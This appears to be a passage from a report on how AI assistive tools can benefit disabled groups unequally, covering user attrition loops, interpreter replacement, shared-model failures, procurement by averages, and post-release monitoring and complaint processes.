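Hashimoto and colleagues tested part of the model on 1,000 online workers, who each retyped ten tweets using an autocomplete system. The tweets were in either African-American English or Standard American English. The researchers built ten versions of the system by training it on five mixtures of the two dialects, using two methods for each. One method minimised the average error. The other, distributionally robust optimisation, ignored the examples the system already handled well and gave extra weight to those it handled worst. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used the answers to simulate how the two groups would change over time.

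Robust training raised the share of the minority group who said they would stay from 70% to 85%, but left the majority slightly worse off. By the formula above, cutting departures from 30% to 15% doubles a group's long-run size. But the experiment shows only that people say they would give up a worse tool, which is weaker evidence than observing them leave. The workers also did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed.

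The robust method would suit assistive AI in one respect: it needs no group labels, and developers seldom know which users are disabled. However, it gives weight to whatever the system gets wrong, so a recording of a passing lorry may get as much weight as a sentence from someone with severe dysarthria. Hashimoto and colleagues do not resolve how to tell such cases apart.

### When both groups stay

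Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that a fairness rule can fail to stop one group leaving if it equalises something other than what drives people away. The dictation app in the earlier example makes equally many errors for people who can correct them on a keyboard and people who have to correct them by voice. If those who correct by voice get tired and leave, the app will still pass a test of equal accuracy every month. To keep them, the developer would have to equalise the effort of correction.

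Field evidence comes from a music service. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions and counted listeners as lost after 30 consecutive days of inactivity. Close to half of the listeners with mostly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. Listeners who left also tended to click on items further down the list of recommendations, which suggests that the ranking suited them less well. But niche listeners may differ in other ways, and this comparison doesn't show that their departure made later recommendations worse. Giving up a music service is also a much smaller loss than giving up a communication aid.

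In Shashidhar and colleagues' model, the smaller group leaves entirely only if the larger group's share of the population exceeds a threshold, which depends on how easily the system can tell the groups apart. In one simulated system with a threshold of 35%, group B disappeared when group A made up half of the population, but both groups stayed when A made up a quarter. The threshold can move as people come and go. In another simulation, use by both groups grew at first, and then B's fell to nothing. Developers should therefore keep checking each group's use, even if both groups grow in the first few months.

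Competition may help. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, a theoretical paper from 2022, finds that when users can choose between several services, each group settles on one, the services specialise, and outcomes are better than with a single service. This would help people with dysarthria only if some company found it worthwhile to serve them, and few companies may want a market of 500 customers.

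Researchers still need to observe the whole loop, in which bad results drive users away and the next version then serves their group worse. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) tested how people react to unfair decisions, but the AI in the experiment never changed, and the paper leaves the loop to future work. It also suggests that a company could keep users for a while by advising them on how to get a better decision, without making the system fairer. A low departure rate therefore doesn't prove that groups benefit equally.

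Collecting more data from a shrinking group will not always repair the damage either. Jutta Treviranus, who chaired the committee behind the Canadian standard, describes testing decision systems for driverless cars in about 2013 (Feingold, Treviranus and colleagues, 2026, in *Digital Accessibility Ethics*). Every system decided to drive on and would have hit a friend of hers who crosses the road by pushing her wheelchair backwards. The developers added much more data on wheelchair users at crossings, but the systems then made the same decision with more confidence, because nearly all the people in the new data moved forwards. This is one person's account of old systems, but it shows why developers need to check results for unusual users after adding data.

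### When the tool replaces a person

An employer that buys automatic captions may stop paying for a captioner, and a hospital that uses a signing avatar (an animated figure that signs) may stop booking interpreters. People who relied on the captioner or interpreters are then worse off, like group D in the earlier example.

Deaf organisations raised this concern well before the current generation of AI. WFD and WASLI (2018), the world federations of deaf people and of sign language interpreters, jointly criticised how public authorities were deciding where and when to use signing avatars. According to *Sign language in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, a book from the European Union of the Deaf, companies increasingly present avatars and automatic translation as cheaper alternatives to professional interpreters. The British Deaf Association (2025) complains that others have named signers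 as likely beneficiaries of AI while doing little to engage them effectively. efsli (2025), the European interpreters' forum, also objects that developers often build these tools without enough input from the people they affect. Interpreters have jobs to protect, but deaf people's own organisations are also worried, even though deaf people would gain a great deal from cheap translation that worked.

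Documented cases are much rarer than warnings. In The Professional Interpreter's *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting* (2026), a conference interpreter describes sending an estimate to a client, who asked for a new one with AI instead of human interpreters. The interpreter refused and explained the risks. This case involved spoken languages, and it shows only that a buyer wanted to switch.

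A better-documented withdrawal, unrelated to AI, took place at the United Nations in 2026. According to the International Disability Alliance's *After days of uncertainty, full accessibility guaranteed for 34th Session*, the UN office in Geneva announced that it was too short of cash to provide accessibility services for the UN's own committee on disability rights. The Japanese Federation of the Deaf (2026) objected that a deaf committee member would have had to pay for three interpreters and captioning himself. Disability organisations around the world protested, and the World Federation of the Deaf (2026) reported on 19 February that the UN had restored interpretation, captioning and Braille for the coming sessions.

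If human help was insecure even there, it is probably less secure for an employee with no international federation to protest on their behalf. An organisation that needs to save money can also defend cutting that help more easily if it can offer software instead.

Once the human help is gone, the evidence that people needed it can disappear too. A yearly conference might have 40 deaf participants, 30 of whom follow captions well and ten of whom need an interpreter. If the organisers replaced the interpreters with automatic captions and the ten stopped coming, next year's survey would find that all the deaf participants were happy with the captions. PDX A11Y UX's *Captions Are Still English* (2026) explains that English is a second language for many deaf people, so even perfect captions would not have helped some of those ten.

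But often there is no human service to lose. *Jewish Deaf Association trains BSL workers to interpret at hospital appointments* (Cregor, 2026) reports that the British charity is responding to shortages in the National Health Service. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Position Paper on the right of deaf people* defends deaf people's right to choose their interpreters, and says there are too few qualified interpreters of International Sign, which deaf people use at international events. A patient with no interpreter may reasonably prefer an imperfect tool to nothing.

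Even then, the tool has to suit the task. *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (Glenn, 2026) describes a free tool that turns American Sign Language into text on Google's Android phones, for web searches and messages. A hospital appointment is not low-stakes, and because the tool translates in only one direction, the patient would also need another way to understand the doctor.

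### One model inside many products

Some people use a general model as an assistive tool. UT News' *Access Granted* (2026) describes Jaxsen Day, a doctoral student with low vision who talks to ChatGPT to find articles, organise files and navigate the university library's databases. The University of Texas hopes to turn Day's workarounds into tools for everyone. If many tools use the same model, they may all fail the same people, much as DALL-E 2 reproduced CLIP's trouble with disability objects.

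Suppose three apps each fail 10% of users. All three will fail the same user in one case out of 1,000 if their failures are unrelated (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but in one case out of ten if they fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether building apps on a shared model makes them more likely to fail the same people, and found mixed results. The results depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task.

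Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that the same people are shut out. The dysarthria test gives their doubt some support, because nearly all the models from competing companies did worst on speakers with cerebral palsy. A choice of models does little for people whose speech is rare in every model's training data. A shared model also has an advantage, because repairing it can improve every product that uses it.

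The clearest danger is to people who check one app against another. If two apps each misread 5% of medicine doses independently, both will misread the same dose only 0.25% of the time. If both use the same model, that could rise to 5%, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Independent judgement can also matter in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers who all rely on one algorithm can make worse hiring decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any single employer.

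### Getting the tool, and keeping it

A tool can help a group's users a great deal and still do little for the group, because some people never get it and others stop using it:

benefit to the whole group = share who can get the tool × share of those who keep using it × average benefit to those who keep using it

Suppose 90% of group A can get a communication app, 80% of them keep it, and it raises their success at everyday tasks by 10 points. The average benefit across the whole group is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 points. In group B, the app raises success by 20 points, but only half can get it and half of those keep it, so the average benefit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5 points. A test of current users alone would show that B gains twice as much as A. These averages assume that people who stop using the app are no worse off than before they started, which is false if their employer has cancelled other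 help in the meantime.

Access often depends on decisions made for other reasons. Google's sign language tool is free, but people need a suitable phone to use it. WCSU's *Screens are leaving schools fast* (2026) reports that some disabled students rely on the screens that schools are removing. Removing screens may suit most pupils but take away the only device on which one pupil can write.

Price can have the same effect. The most accurate general system in the Braille test costs over 50 cents per image, so someone who used it to read ten signs or labels a day would pay more than $150 a month, while a sighted person reads them for free.

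People also have to learn to use the tool. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, more disabled than nondisabled people met accessibility barriers when learning to use AI. The most common barriers, according to Silverman and colleagues, were inaccessible videos, hard-to-understand material and training that required a mouse. Of all respondents, 92% had taught themselves by trying things out and only 9% had learned through an employer, although 26% would have liked to. Someone who can't use the training may give up on a tool that would have worked for them.

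The survey left out people who had given up on AI, and even a count of them would not show why they stopped. A person with ALS may stop using a speech recogniser because it never worked, because they can no longer speak, or because they have found something better. The developer should treat only the first as a failure of the product, though in the second case it may need to offer another way to communicate.

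### Buying on the average

A purchasing department often chooses one product for thousands of people and keeps it for years. Suppose an organisation with 5,000 employees, 50 of whom have a speech disorder, compares two dictation products.

| Product | Error for 4,950 employees | Error for 50 employees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 60% | 5.6% |
| Y | 6% | 20% | 6.1% |

X has the better average and, if everyone dictates the same amount, produces fewer errors in total, because it prevents more errors for the 4,950 than it adds for the 50. But the organisation doesn't have to give everyone the same product. If it had results by group, it could buy X for most employees and 50 licences for Y. The averages alone would give it no reason to consider this, and the 50 would have a 60% error rate until the contract ended.

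No study cited here measures how often buyers make this mistake. The nearest evidence concerns human interpreters. *Who owns our access?*, from the National Union of British Sign Language Interpreters (NUBSLI), says public bodies increasingly buy interpreting by competitive tender, from large agencies and over remote platforms. The union is an interested party, and its complaint is about outsourcing rather than AI. But buyers would also use tenders like these to decide whether software can replace some of the interpreters, and a single quality score would hide the people the software can't serve.

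### Evidence that gaps can narrow

Unequal benefit does not have to become entrenched. The companies in the Gender Shades audit narrowed their gaps within about a year, and retraining on dysarthric speech roughly halved the difference in error rates between speakers with cerebral palsy and those with Parkinson's disease. Neither result depended on keeping badly served customers, because the auditors and the Speech Accessibility Project had collected the data separately.

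General progress can also reverse the loss of users. In the dictation example, suppose a much better model cuts monthly departures from 10% to 5% in group A and from 40% to 10% in group B. A then settles at 18,000 users and B at 1,000, so B's share rises from 2.7% to 5.3%. The worse-served group's share rises whenever its departure rate falls by a larger proportion than the other group's.

Some tools already give the most help to people with few alternatives. The child-protection experiment may be one case, though its estimates by group were uncertain. Voice assistants may be another. Silverman and colleagues found that 82% of blind and low-vision users of voice assistants dictated messages with them, compared with 54% of sighted users, and 74% played audiobooks or music, compared with 44%. These figures measure use rather than benefit, and they leave out people who gave up on voice assistants.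 Still, they are evidence against the idea that disabled users always stop using products made for the general public.

The loop is therefore most likely where a company relies on its customers' data, the badly served group is small, and nobody outside the company is testing or collecting data for that group. Speech recognition for people with severe dysarthria who speak a language other than English is a good example.

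### What to log, and with whose consent

Developers can check at modest cost whether unequal benefit is becoming entrenched after release. For each use, the software can record the date, the version, whether the person finished the task, how many corrections they made and whether they switched to a human, without keeping what they said or photographed. Developers should make one separate request for permission to keep recordings and another for any details about disability.

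People who refuse logging should still get the full product. Many will refuse. In Silverman and colleagues' survey, 36% of disabled people and 43% of nondisabled people put privacy ahead of the benefits of AI. Since those who agree may differ from those who don't, the developer also needs a short survey that doesn't depend on logs. The foundation's survey is a good model because people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language, and the questions were in plain language.

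Developers should also keep a panel of volunteers from each group and test every new version on the same people's recordings, so that the results aren't affected when customers leave. For figures from live use, they can weight each group by its share of new users. In the dictation example, the average error would then stay at 13% instead of appearing to fall to 10.8%.

### Counting the people who stopped

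The count should start with everyone who began using the system in a given month and follow them for six months or a year. The developer has to decide how long someone must be inactive to count as having stopped. Thirty days may be right for a music app, but a person who uses an app only to read bank statements may open it once a month. A sensible limit would be two or three times that person's usual gap between uses.

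The developer should then contact some of those who stopped and ask why. Suppose 100 people start and 60 are still using the tool after six months, of whom 48 say it helps them. A report on current users would give a success rate of 80%. Among all 100 who started, the true figure could be from 48%, if the tool helped none of the 40 who left, to 88%, if it helped them all. If ten of the 40 reply and two say it helped, the range narrows to 50% to 80%. Publishing this range is more honest than guessing a single figure, and a small company can collect the replies by telephone.

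### When to step in

The developer should set limits with disabled people's organisations before release, so that nobody can change the limits after seeing the results. The table gives examples.

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| One credible report of serious harm | Warn users and investigate at once |
| Eight of a group's 40 users leave in a month, when four is normal | Interview them and test the system again for that group |
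| A new version does worse for one group on the panel | Keep the old version available to that group |
| Requests for human help go unanswered | Restore the help before extending the tool to more people |

The second limit allows for chance. If 10% of users normally leave each month, eight or more of 40 will leave in about 4% of months, which means a false alarm roughly every two years. A rise to 40% will almost certainly cross the limit in the first month. A rise to 20% will cross it only a little more than half the time in any one month, so the developer should also look at several months together.

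The standard from Accessibility Standards Canada forbids organisations to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm merely because they can't quantify the risk. It also requires them to stop using a system that no longer meets its accessibility or equity criteria. But switching off a tool that people have chosen could hurt those it still helps. In that case it is better to bring back the human service, warn the group concerned, and let everyone else keep using the tool. Buyers need a contract that allows this and that they can end if results for one group get worse.

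### Complaints and a human alternative

People can't use a voice menu to report that it doesn't understand them. Users should be able to complain in writing, by phone to a person, or by video in sign language, or have a relative or support worker complain for them. Most people will want to deal with a human for some problems. For example, 73% of Silverman and colleagues' respondents preferred a human to a chatbot if they had to share private information such as an account number. The Accessibility Standards Canada standard adds a timeline for replies, the chance to complain anonymously, a right of appeal and a public register of harms.

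Complaints will still miss mistakes that users can't detect. To find these mistakes, a developer of an image description app could ask volunteers to share a few photographs each month and have a sighted person check the app's answers.

Whoever deploys the tool, such as an employer or hospital, should be responsible for providing the human alternative, because a small developer can't employ interpreters across a country. The alternative needs its own budget, and nobody should be penalised for choosing it. The organisation should start recording how many hours of human help people request, how many they get and how long they wait before it introduces the tool, and continue afterwards. If requests fall, it should ask people why, since some may no longer need the help and others may have given up asking. Published before-and-after figures from even a few dozen employers and hospitals would show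 how often software displaces captioners and interpreters.
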